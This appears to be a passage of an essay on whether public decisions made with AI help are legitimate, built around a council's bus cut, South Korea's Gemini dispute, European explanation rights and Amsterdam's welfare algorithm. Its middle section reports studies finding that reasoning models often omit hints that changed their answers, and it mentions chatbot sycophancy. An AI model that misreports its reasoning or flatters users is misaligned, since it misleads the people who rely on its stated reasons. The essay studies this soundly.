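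Many people think accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would sensibly choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine is a special case, because trials have measured the treatment and patients have grounds to trust doctors whose interests match their own. Decisions by people in power often lack these safeguards. If a judge detains a defendant because software predicts his re-arrest, nobody will learn what he would have done if released. The bus cut is an intermediate case, because the council can count stranded passengers afterwards but can't tell from the total whether it was fair to put motorists' convenience ahead of night-shift workers' journey home.

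In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) answers the objection by asking whether accurate systems lead to accurate decisions. In one experiment he describes, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with advice from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time. Because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed, they were right 53.9 per cent of the time, compared with 55.5 per cent for people without advice. In another experiment, professional recruiters did worse with a system that was 85 per cent accurate than with one that was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they made less effort.

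These results show that an accurate system does not necessarily lead to accurate decisions, but they don't show that explanations would have helped. Buijsman reports that the usual technical methods of explaining AI outputs have brought little or no improvement. He also accepts that the argument from outcomes is no reason to reject an opaque system that still produces better results. Lazar's case therefore depends on his second step, and someone who thinks good results are enough has no reason to accept his conclusion.

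A more important limitation for the passenger is that the duty Lazar describes is owed mainly to the political community. She therefore shares her claim with everyone in town, including the neighbour who never takes the bus. Lazar even accepts that when officials reach the right decision in the wrong way, the person affected will often have no valid complaint of her own, although the community does. A claim specific to the passenger needs another basis.

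### Explanations that people can use

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. To justify a right, one must show that it protects an important and widespread interest from a threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that nobody could reasonably reject the burdens it imposes. She argues that a right to explanation protects "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to look after their own interests in institutions they cannot easily avoid. This includes influencing the rules, planning one's life around them and getting mistakes corrected.

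One of Vredenburgh's examples is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. Every application involved a personality test, and he learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh asks what would have happened if Behm's father had not been a lawyer. Most people could do little with the word "red", because they would not know what the test was supposed to measure or why an employer would care about it.

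People therefore need different explanations for different purposes. To plan, they need a causal explanation of what tends to produce the result they want. To influence a rule or contest its application, they need a normative explanation, which states the rule and the main reasons for it. Giving a normative explanation is less demanding than public reason, because the decision-maker has to state the reasons but need not find ones that every reasonable person would accept. It can still be enough to help people, as when campaigns that publicised Robodebt's averaging method helped them correct their debts without a detailed account of each case.

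Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, objects that it is difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems the kind of explanation people have reason to want, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Vredenburgh anticipates a version of this problem, in which simple explanations of complex systems may be inaccurate and accurate ones may be useless to non-experts. She proposes that institutions describe their rules in general terms and provide free experts to help people, as caseworkers do in welfare offices. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, a state senator complained that people refused for "failure to cooperate" no longer had anyone to call.

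Taylor's objection is strongest where software effectively decides, as it may with credit or benefits. It is weaker against the council, because the passenger needs the councillors' own reasons. The councillors must have such reasons, but they don't have to extract them from a chatbot.

Vredenburgh's argument doesn't fit the buses perfectly either. She is mostly concerned with general rules, and no amount of planning would have let the passenger keep her route. The passenger can answer the council's reasons, but that is pointless unless someone has to listen. Vredenburgh similarly remarks that an explanation of why an office denied someone's benefits cannot overturn the denial without an appeals process.

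### Daniels and Sabin's four conditions

Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, made appeals part of their standard for legitimate decisions. From the late 1990s they studied American health insurers and asked what could make it legitimate for an insurer to refuse a patient a treatment that might help. Fair-minded people disagree about how much priority the sickest patients should have, and about whether small benefits to many people can outweigh a large benefit to a few. Since no agreed principle settles these questions, Daniels and Sabin looked for a process that patients could accept as fair even when it went against them. Their process, called accountability for reasonableness, has four conditions.

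| Condition | An insurer refuses to cover a drug | A council cuts a bus route after an AI proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | It publishes the refusal and the reasons | It publishes the cut, the reasons and the part that the AI system played |
| Relevance | It relies on reasons that fair-minded people consider relevant to meeting patients' needs within a budget | It relies on need, cost and alternatives, and gives the system's ranking no weight of its own |
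| Appeal and revision | Patients can challenge the refusal, and new evidence or arguments can change it | Passengers can challenge both the figures and the list of options, and the council can vote again |
| Enforcement | A regulator or similar body makes sure that the insurer meets the other conditions | An auditor, ombudsman or court does the same, and can obtain the prompts and drafts |

Appeals are awkward when an AI system has supplied the options. In an ordinary appeal, an officer considers whether the council chose properly among the options before it. A passenger who thinks parking charges should have been on the list needs an appeal that also examines the question the official typed into the chatbot. Such an appeal will not help her much if the officer hearing it puts the same question to the same chatbot.

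Enforcement can happen outside the courts. Georgetown Law (2026) argues that American government agencies suffer from a court-centred idea of legitimacy that no longer serves its purpose. It recommends transparency and demystification, care and respect, and oversight throughout an agency's work, from policy-making to enforcement. An ombudsman who could see the prompts within a fortnight would probably help the passenger more than a court judgment in two years.

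The four conditions inherit a difficulty from Rawls, because someone has to say who counts as fair-minded. A council can also meet all four conditions and still make a bad decision. Daniels and Sabin turned to procedure because people could not agree on which decisions were good, so this possibility is more a consequence of their approach than an oversight.

### Reasons without full transparency

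Publicity in Daniels and Sabin's sense covers only decisions and the reasons for them. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht argue that disclosing less is also better if the goal is perceived legitimacy. They contrast transparency about the process, such as meetings, training data and code, with "transparency in rationale", which means telling the public what the decision is, the grounds for it and who is accountable for it. They generally favor transparency in rationale, whether officials are setting a system's goals, programmers are building it or an office is using it.

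They argue that officials hesitate to change their minds in front of an audience or to ask questions that might sound stupid, and that AI raises many such questions. They also argue that citizens cannot find the important page among thousands, and that suspicious citizens will assume the published code is not the real code. They add that decision-making is messier than most people imagine, so seeing it up close may lower the public's opinion of it.

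A short justification avoids these problems. In de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht's example, a bank refuses a customer a loan and tells her that a loan of this size requires a certain amount of collateral, because a certain percentage of borrowers with less have defaulted. If she thinks the refusal is unfair, the clerk starts an appeal. She knows what counted against her and what to do about it without having to read any code.

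This is plausible, though de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht admit that their analysis relies on many assumptions and guesses. The analysis also concerns what people believe, and people can be satisfied with an illegitimate decision. They reduce that danger by leaving room for auditors and researchers to examine the systems.

The more serious worry is that a decision-maker who must publish reasons, but not the process, can choose first and rationalise afterwards. In 2018 Wilbur Ross, the US commerce secretary, announced that the census would ask about citizenship, saying this would help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The records showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. In 2019 the Supreme Court found that the stated reason seemed contrived. Because the reason was a respectable one, nobody could have discovered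 this from the reason alone.

In response, de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht cite research by Daniel Naurin, who found that lobbyists in the European Union presented serious arguments even behind closed doors, so public and private reasoning may differ less than cynics suppose. They also quote John Stuart Mill's remark that a person who must account for his actions has to work out beforehand what he will say.

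Neither answer is fully convincing. Naurin's evidence on lobbyists shows that private arguments can be respectable, but not that the published arguments decided the matter. The discipline Mill describes works partly because a good justification is hard to write. A chatbot makes it easy, even for opposite conclusions, as AlgorithmWatch's test with the two politicians' offices showed.

Even when the published reasons are good ones, they should be the reasons the councillors acted on, because an appeal is worth having only if the decision depends on the reasons given for it. Suppose the council says that only nine people use the bus after eight in the evening, and the passenger proves that forty do. If the councillors relied on that figure, they have to reconsider. If they added it only for appearance, they will find another reason, and she could go on refuting them for years. Councillors should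 therefore write down their reasons before they vote, together with what they asked the AI system and what would change their minds. That is more than de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht require, but far less than publishing everything.

Buijsman suggests also testing whether people can explain the final decision without referring to the opaque AI system that helped them. He thinks even high-stakes decisions can pass this test if the system supports people's reasoning, but that problems arise when its output is nearly the decision itself and people merely check it.

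### South Korea's argument over Gemini

A dispute in South Korea in October 2026 is a suitable case for this check. The country had just launched two bodies, the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and the Prosecution Service. On 20 October the investigation agency's first chief, Kim Ji-yong, attended a Cabinet meeting chaired by President Lee Jae Myung. Heads of investigative bodies had customarily stayed away from these meetings. The opposition objected that the agency should keep its distance because it might one day have to investigate the president, his party or his officials.

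Lee replied the next day with a post on X headed "I asked Gemini", according to The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*. He shared an answer from Gemini, Google's chatbot, that keeping the two chiefs out of Cabinet contradicted the Government Organization Act, which places their agencies under the president's authority.

Opposition politicians then consulted Gemini themselves. Kim Jae-won of the main opposition People Power Party got an answer warning that attendance could make the investigators look less independent. His colleague Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary audit that Gemini's answer described regular attendance as inappropriate. Na Kyung-won, from the same party, accused Lee of obtaining "a biased answer through a biased question". The newspaper Segye Ilbo reports that she then published a Gemini answer of her own and used it to demand that the chiefs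 stop attending. Another colleague, Park Soo-young, said it was well known that Gemini gives agreeable answers to people who press it, which is the sycophancy described earlier.

The answers mostly concern different questions, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. A president can have legal authority over an agency even if having its chief in Cabinet damages the agency's reputation for independence. Neither side could settle the matter by quoting Gemini, and the opposition's quotations were no better as reasons than the president's. The People Power Party's leader, Jang Dong-hyeok, reported a Gemini answer that Lee's criminal trials, which courts had suspended when he took office, should "of course" resume.

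Lee's office denied that he was relying on AI to govern. His senior secretary for public relations, Sung Ki-hong, said Lee had only checked facts about the law. The timing supports the denial. Lee had been calling for the chiefs to attend since January, and Kim Ji-yong had already done so before the post appeared, so there is no sign that Gemini's answer produced the decision. Lee Jun-seok, an opposition lawmaker, joked that the country might as well replace the president with Gemini, but the evidence here makes that unfair.

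The office's description was still an understatement. The Act places the agencies under the president, which is a fact about the law, but whether the critics' demand contradicts the Act is a matter of legal argument and was the point in dispute. Lee gave another account on 22 October. According to OhmyNews, he said he had quoted Gemini so that people could feel how far the criticism departed from elementary logic and fact, not because he lacked the answer. If so, he was using the quotation to embarrass his critics, who could hardly be expected to accept it as a reason.

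Lee's other arguments do not depend on Gemini. He pointed out that the constitution and the Act put every agency, including the weather and fire services, under the direction of the president and prime minister. Anyone can check this, but it shows only that he may supervise the investigators, and his critics were asking whether the investigators' chief belonged in Cabinet. He added that abandoning supervision would be a ground for impeachment and even a crime. This seems to go too far, because keeping a chief out of Cabinet does not mean abandoning supervision. If it did, earlier presidents who followed the custom would also have been guilty.

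Lee was more persuasive when he asked whether his critics would prefer him to supervise the agency behind closed doors. This addressed their actual fear, hidden influence, and offered them a meeting they could watch. A public meeting does not prove that the investigators are safe from pressure, since the president can still telephone their chief in private. Lee also promised not to direct investigations in specific cases, and his office said that Cabinet meetings would not discuss individual investigations or prosecutions. The opposition can hold him to that, at least in open session.

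Han Dong-hoon, a former justice minister and now an independent lawmaker, asked why South Korea had kept investigators out of Cabinet for so long. It was a good question to put to a president whose own trials are suspended, because such a custom protects the appearance of independence as well as actual independence. President Lee's promise about specific cases addresses actual independence. On appearances, he replied that keeping the chiefs out of public meetings would not guarantee neutrality. That may well be true, but Han could agree and still think that bringing them in would make matters worse.

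## Whether an AI system's account of its reasoning can supply those reasons

South Korea's politicians mostly quoted Gemini's conclusions at one another, but any of them could have asked the chatbot how it reached its answer and received several confidently worded paragraphs. The council could ask the same about its ranked list of bus cuts. If those paragraphs could serve as the reasons owed to the passenger, councillors would only have to forward them to her. Whether an account can serve this purpose depends largely on its kind, because AI systems can come with several kinds and each gives her quite different information.

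### Three accounts of one bus route

Suppose the council uses a simple program that scores each bus route for closure. An average route scores 50, and any route above 70 goes on the list of cuts. The program adds 10 points for every pound the cost per journey is above average, and half a point for every evening passenger below average. It subtracts a point for every 100 metres the walk to the next stop is above average. The passenger's route, number 14, scores 75.

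A feature attribution divides a result among the inputs that produced it. In a program this simple, each input's share is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average, so cost contributes 10 × (6 − 4) = 20 points.

| Input | Average route | Route 14 | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per journey | £4 | £6 | +20 |
| Evening passengers | 29 | 9 | +10 |
| Walk to the next stop | 500 m | 1,000 m | −5 |

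More complex systems have no fixed weight for each input. A common method for estimating each input's effect in these systems is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). In principle, SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the difference each one makes to the output.

The passenger learns from the table that cost mattered most, and she can dispute its figure of nine evening passengers. But she doesn't learn why an extra pound per journey should count as much as twenty missing passengers.

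A counterfactual explanation states what change would have altered the result. Route 14 would have stayed off the list with 19 evening passengers. This is more useful to her, because if she can prove that forty people use the bus in the evening, the score falls to 59.5 and the route stays off the list. But the route would also have stayed off the list if each journey had cost 50 pence less. She may ask her neighbours to take the bus if the council tells her about the passengers, or ask what the bus company is charging for if it tells her about the cost.

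Whoever picks the counterfactual therefore influences what she does next. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that counterfactual explanations give people more power to get what they want, but also give the state more power over them. She imagines a child-protection system that tells parents what they must do to get a child back, such as keep appointments or move house. They would have little choice but to comply, and no way to question whether the change was relevant to the child's safety, whereas parents can argue with a caseworker who makes demands. Pamuk adds that counterfactuals make the outcome look like the individual's responsibility. The passenger's neighbours might well conclude that they lost the bus because they didn't use it enough, even though someone at the council had set the threshold at 70.

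The third kind of account is a language model's written reasoning. Someone who asks why route 14 is on the list might get the answer that it costs more than comparable routes, carries few people in the evening and serves an area with good alternatives. This account is the easiest of the three to read and the only one that looks like an argument. But the claim about good alternatives is wrong, because the long walk to the next stop counted against closure.

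We can spot that mistake only because we have the scoring rule to compare against. If a language model had ranked the routes itself, there would be no such rule. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, point out that a model's recommendation and its reasons come from the same process of generating probable text. They treat the reasons as plausible stories that fit the recommendation, and note that asking the same question again can produce a different verdict.

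### Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Faithfulness is the degree to which a system's stated reasons match what produced its output. Since nobody can simply look up a language model's rule, researchers test faithfulness from outside by planting a hint:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
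3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to C. Only the hint has changed, so it probably caused the switch, although researchers have to allow for switches that happen by chance.
4. They read the model's reasoning in those cases and count how often it mentions the hint.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, reports the results of this test on models that write out long reasoning before they answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Anthropic's own model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mentioned it 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

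Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 described the influence of a hint 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model that does not reason at length. R1's two scores probably differ because the two studies used different hints and counted mentions differently, so neither score is a general measure of R1's honesty.

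In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues tested models without hints. They asked pairs of opposite questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A, and looked for models that kept giving contradictory answers with a plausible argument for each. The rate of such contradictions was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini, 0.37 per cent for R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Blatant contradiction on factual questions was therefore already rare in the better models of 2025. Their successors may do better or worse.

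METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that when a model had to work something out in writing to benefit from a hint, its reasoning nearly always showed that it had used the hint. This is reassuring for complicated calculations but less so for a council, because a model can use an official's remark that members are keen to avoid upsetting motorists without working anything out. The remark resembles the professor's opinion, the sort of hint that models often followed without mentioning it.

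### Persuasive reasons and wrong answers

Unfaithful reasons would do less harm if readers noticed when the conclusion was wrong. In 2024, Lane and colleagues ran an experiment with MIT Solve, a programme that funds social entrepreneurs, to examine what readers do with the reasons an AI system gives. The 228 participants screened 48 real entries to a health equity competition, advancing or rejecting each on five criteria. Three criteria were factual, such as whether a prototype existed, and two were matters of judgement, such as whether the entry was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

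Each screener worked under two of three conditions: alone, with a recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with the recommendation and written reasons for it. Lane and colleagues report how often the screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's. The first column covers decisions that screeners made alone, without seeing GPT-4's recommendation.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
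|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject | 38% | about 60% | 65% |
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Most of the increase came from simply seeing the recommendation. The written reasons made no significant difference on the factual criteria, but on the two criteria that required judgement, screeners followed GPT-4's recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with reasons. Experts were affected as much as students and recent graduates.

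Agreeing with GPT-4 is a mistake only when GPT-4 is wrong. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a conference version of the study covering 3,002 decisions, Lane and colleagues report that people given AI recommendations, with or without written reasons, did better than people working alone. The reasons increased compliance but did not improve decisions further. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) describes research from the same experiment with less favorable results for the reasons. Recommendations alone improved decisions, while recommendations with reasons did not, and the reasons led people to reject substantially more entries that an independent expert panel thought should advance.

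The two accounts differ on whether advice with reasons is better than no advice, but in both, recommendations with reasons worked no better than recommendations alone. Wright calls all 228 screeners experienced evaluators, although only 72 were experts. The screeners had two and a half minutes for each entry, whereas a councillor with a week to read the papers could check much more.

It matters for legitimacy that the extra mistakes were rejections. A judge at the next stage can still turn down an entry that a screener wrongly advances, but nobody looks again at one that was wrongly rejected. Its author is the person the organisation owes reasons to.

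Other experiments suggest that fluent explanations help less than people hope, though it is less certain that they do harm. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes studies by Cohen, Kraus, Feng and Bloch. In one, people caught 16.2 per cent of an AI system's mistakes after reading its explanation, and 37.5 per cent when they saw only its estimate of how likely it was to be right. In August 2026 the researchers changed their paper's title from *The Persuasion Paradox* to a milder one and reported that the differences between the four kinds of support they compared were not statistically significant (p = .055).

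*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) likewise found that written explanations somewhat increased reliance on AI predictions without substantially changing accuracy. DHInsights (2026) reports on a study in which family doctors and members of the public judged images of skin lesions. In some situations, explanations appeared to do more harm than good.

Explanations can also help people reject objectionable reasoning, as their supporters hope. In a lending experiment, Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, found that people were more likely to override an AI system's profitable recommendation when an explanation revealed that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. The results may differ from those for GPT-4 because this explanation exposed something a reader could object to, whereas GPT-4's reasons supported its conclusion. But when their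 bonuses depended on repayment, participants asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. A council that needs to save money may likewise avoid asking why an AI system recommended a particular cut.

### What experts tell their clients

In an office, the person who receives an AI system's account is often not the person affected, and has to explain the decision to someone else. Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *‘Let Me Explain’*, studied this at a German bank, a plant-breeding company and the recruitment department of a consumer goods firm. In each, managers had introduced an AI system whose decisions staff could not easily overrule but still had to present to clients.

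At the bank, the system decided on loans and gave loan consultants a page of reasons for each refusal. The consultants often could not understand the page, and they feared that customers would stop needing them. They kept the screen turned away from customers and gave their own reasons. One consultant found it "quite convenient" to blame inflation or the currency market for a new income threshold, since the customer could not know otherwise. In a meeting the researchers observed, a consultant told a customer that his credit history was the problem. The customer said he had no outstanding debts, but the consultant insisted, and the customer gave up, saying "Mhm, okay, weird."

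He now has a reason that may be false, and he may spend weeks trying to correct a credit record that has no errors. A published algorithm would probably not have helped him, because the gap was between the consultant's explanation and the system's decision. The practice lasted because customers rarely came back and those who doubted the explanation could try another bank, so consultants seldom learned that anything was wrong.

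The plant breeders began in the same way. When the machine rejected a batch, seed sorters, who had judged seed by eye and hand, blamed colour or size, even when "that was not the reason from the model". But they dealt with the same supply chain managers every week, and the managers complained that "colour" did not help them decide which country to send the seed to. The sorters studied the machine's images and compared them with how plants grew. They could eventually show a manager which feature suggested that some seeds would come up late.

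Mayer and colleagues conclude that experts keep their authority when they learn what clients need and fit their explanations to it. By authority they mean that clients accept the experts' decisions, which is closer to perceived legitimacy than to legitimacy. The seed sorters' explanations probably became truer as well as more convincing, because the sorters tested them against results in the field. But the sorters' skill at explaining also helped managers dismiss complaints from seed buyers, the dissenters in this case, and refuse them refunds.

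The recruiters had the opposite problem from the loan consultants. Senior managers had never thought much of the recruiters' judgement, so the recruiters presented the system's personality scores and graphs as data-driven facts. One recruiter admitted to having "no clue why these traits were chosen". Showing managers the system's output added little that they could question.

### People misreport their reasons too

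As the loan consultants show, human explanations can be unfaithful, and people often misreport their reasons unintentionally. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned its position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. If we accept people's reasons despite this, it seems unfair to reject a chatbot's because it leaves out a hint.

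The comparison is partly fair, and a chatbot is easier to test than a councillor. But councillors also commit themselves to the reasons they state, while a chatbot's reason commits nobody until someone adopts it. If councillors say they cut route 14 because only nine people used it in the evening, and next year they spare a route with five, residents can accuse them of inconsistency and vote accordingly. Residents can hold them to the stated reason even if the councillors were wrong about their own motives.

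Suppose the councillors read the model's case for cutting route 14, check it, find it convincing and defend it in public as their own. An argument is no worse for having come from a machine, just as a judge may accept a barrister's argument without asking whether the barrister believes it. Once the councillors have adopted the reasons, it no longer matters much whether the text described what went on inside the model.

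This seems right, but only if someone actually checks the claims, such as the three the model made about route 14. Someone can look up the cost in the bus company's accounts and count the evening passengers. Walking to the next stop, a kilometre away, is enough to show that the claim about good alternatives is wrong. The councillors cannot look up whether the saving is worth the loss, so they have to judge that for themselves.

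This kind of checking cannot supply a missing option, such as parking charges, and some claims are hard to check. If the model predicts that most passengers will switch to another route, the councillors need to know what the prediction is based on, so it matters again whether the model's account of its reasoning is faithful. People also may not check. According to the research Wright describes, screeners let persuasive text replace their own verification. Councillors who adopt an argument because it reads well contribute little beyond formal approval.

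### What European law requires

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, people subject to certain automated decisions have a right to an explanation. They can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what that phrase means. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit not good enough.

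The court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The court suggested that telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation) could be enough. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must disclose the method to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

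An invented income threshold like the German loan consultant's would not meet the "actually applied" standard. A company is not always exempt from the duty just because a human signs off on the decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21, 2023), the court treated a credit score as itself an automated decision if the firm that receives it draws strongly on it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more of the decisions that people make with AI's help. It gives people affected by such decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to decisions based on the system's output in areas that the Act lists, such as recruitment, education, credit and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must believe that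 it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date Article 86 would start to apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so one can argue that it already applies. But it depends on the rules that define a high-risk system, which the Omnibus also postponed, so 2 December 2027 is the safer date to rely on.

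Both rights start from a decision about a particular person, and most of what leaders do with AI proposals is not like that.

| Decision | GDPR, after C-203/22 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| A credit score leads automatically to a refused phone contract | Covered | Only where the GDPR does not already give the right |
| A recruiter rejects an applicant after an AI system ranks her low | Covered if the recruiter drew strongly on the ranking | Covered |
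| A council cuts a bus route that a chatbot ranked first | Not covered | Not covered |
| A board closes a warehouse on an AI system's advice | Not covered | Generally not covered, unless a listed system also picks which workers to dismiss |

Neither European right entitles the passenger to know what the official asked the chatbot, because the council did not process her data to reach a result about her and the Act does not list timetable planning as high-risk. National law may still require the council to consult residents or give reasons.

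Extending the individual rights to her might not help much, as a policy Pamuk discusses shows. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for support of Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, and revoke the visas of the students it identified. In the first month and a half, 1,400 revocations were reported. If each student had received a perfect counterfactual, naming the post without which they would have kept the visa, they would have known what to delete but not why the government thought it right to judge students by a program's reading of their posts.

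Pamuk instead proposes a "system-level justification". Officials would have to explain, in terms the public can understand, how a system distributes benefits and burdens, and defend that distribution by standards settled through politics. She argues that publishing technical details would not achieve this, because it mainly empowers the private-sector experts who can read them. For the scoring program, the council would have to tell residents why a pound per journey counts as much as twenty passengers, and who chose 70 as the threshold. It could do this without any special technique, because people picked those numbers. If a chatbot ranked the routes, nobody would have picked any weights, so the council would first have to decide how much each consideration should count and then justify that decision.

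## Who takes part, and at what stage

The council could settle those weights in a closed meeting, or it could first ask the people who use the buses. Consultation is the usual remedy for a decision that looks high-handed, but it can mean anything from a public vote on the council's priorities to a comment box under a finished timetable. Its value depends on who takes part, at what stage, and whether their contributions can change the result.

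| Stage | What the council settles | What the passenger could achieve by taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Whether to save money on buses, and what to protect | Protection for the hospital's night shift |
| Generating options | What goes on the list | The addition of parking charges |
| Choosing | Which option on the list wins | A reprieve for route 14, probably at another route's expense |
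| Reviewing | Whether the decision worked, and whether to reverse it | The return of her bus, if she can show how many people the cut stranded |

Passengers can influence the result without getting their way. A fairer test of their influence is whether a good enough argument would have changed the council's decision. No argument could have changed it if councillors signed a new contract with the bus company before the comments arrived.

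### The all-affected principle

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Its appeal is clearest when elections leave out someone who is affected. Suppose a nurse takes route 14 to the hospital from a village just outside the town. She can't vote for the council, yet cutting the route will harm her more than it harms most of the people who can.

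However, the principle has no clear boundary. The cut also affects the nurse's patients, the motorists who will share the road with former bus passengers, a taxi firm and everyone who pays local taxes. Some people also seem to have no claim to a say in choices that affect them deeply. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick gave the example of a woman with four suitors. Their lives all depend on whom she marries, but none of them gets a vote on it. Robert Goodin added, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), that nobody can say whom a decision affects without knowing what might be decided. He concluded that, under the principle, virtually everyone in the world should have a vote on virtually everything.

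One alternative is to give a say only to those whom a decision binds, but that would probably leave out the nurse again. The objection does less damage if a say need not be a vote. An extra vote makes every other vote count for less, whereas an extra comment costs the council a few minutes of reading. So the principle is a better guide to whom the council should ask than to whom it should enfranchise, and the council can look hardest for the people with most to lose. (Authorities can also ask unevenly, as a police force did in a case that belongs to the discussion of scrutiny and debate.)

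Goodin's point applies to AI proposals. If the chatbot lists only cuts to bus routes, the people affected appear to be bus passengers. A list that included parking charges would have affected motorists and shopkeepers too. A council that uses the list to decide whom to consult may therefore never hear from the people who would have wanted a different list.

### Before and after the shortlist

Suppose the council asks passengers what they think of the four cuts. The woman who uses route 14 can argue for her bus, but within the list she can save it only by passing the cut to somebody else. She then competes with the passengers on route 9, and motorists contribute nothing whoever wins. If the council had asked before the official opened the chatbot, passengers on both routes could have argued together for parking charges.

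She can still write "raise parking charges" in the comment box, but her proposal is at a disadvantage unrelated to its merits, because officials have costed the four cuts and not the charges. Adding a fifth option would mean a later meeting and more work for the officials who produced the list. The questions on the form and the headings under which officials sort the replies probably follow the list too.

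Early consultation also has weaknesses, because people find it hard to respond to a goal as general as saving money, and those who turn up to discuss it are likely to have free evenings or an organisation behind them. Many passengers will take no interest until they see a notice at the stop that route 14 is closing, so a council that listened only at the start would miss them.

Late consultation can be enough when residents helped to set the goal and the weights, and the AI system only applied them. It can also be enough when the decision is easy to reverse, such as a three-month trial of a new timetable, or in an emergency, if a proper review follows. In other cases, whether it is enough depends on the council's willingness to reopen the list. Lack of time is now a weaker excuse for refusing, because an official can give a chatbot the passengers' objections and get a revised list within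 a minute, though costing the new options will still take weeks.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to screen welfare applications with an algorithm shows what people can and cannot change when they join a project after its purpose is set. The city began designing the system, Smart Check, in 2019. It gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits. Applications with high scores went to investigators, who could demand bank records and in some cases visit homes unannounced. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among those they did, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reprints an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

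The city had a Participation Council of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, who advised it on welfare. Officials first presented Smart Check to them in the autumn of 2021, about two years into the work. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalled, "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" In March 2022, after two more meetings, the Participation Council advised the city to stop.

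Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), an account of the project, says the members gave valuable input. The members gave three reasons for their advice: using variables such as year of birth as signs of fraud was discriminatory; processing so much personal data was disproportionate, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent; and the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

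The developers continued the project but removed age and other variables that might discriminate. Openresearch.amsterdam adds that they took more care to show they were using personal data responsibly. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project. Elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in the month when officials had planned to start it. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker of the Green Party, thought it was clear that the city was informing them, not asking them to vote.

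#### What the tests and the pilot found

In May 2022 the city tested the first version on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the model was almost twice as likely to flag people wrongly if they had a non-Western nationality. To correct this, the developers reweighted the 3,400 past investigations used as training data. They gave less weight to justified investigations of non-Western nationals and more to justified investigations of Western nationals, and did the reverse for unjustified investigations. The gap almost disappeared.

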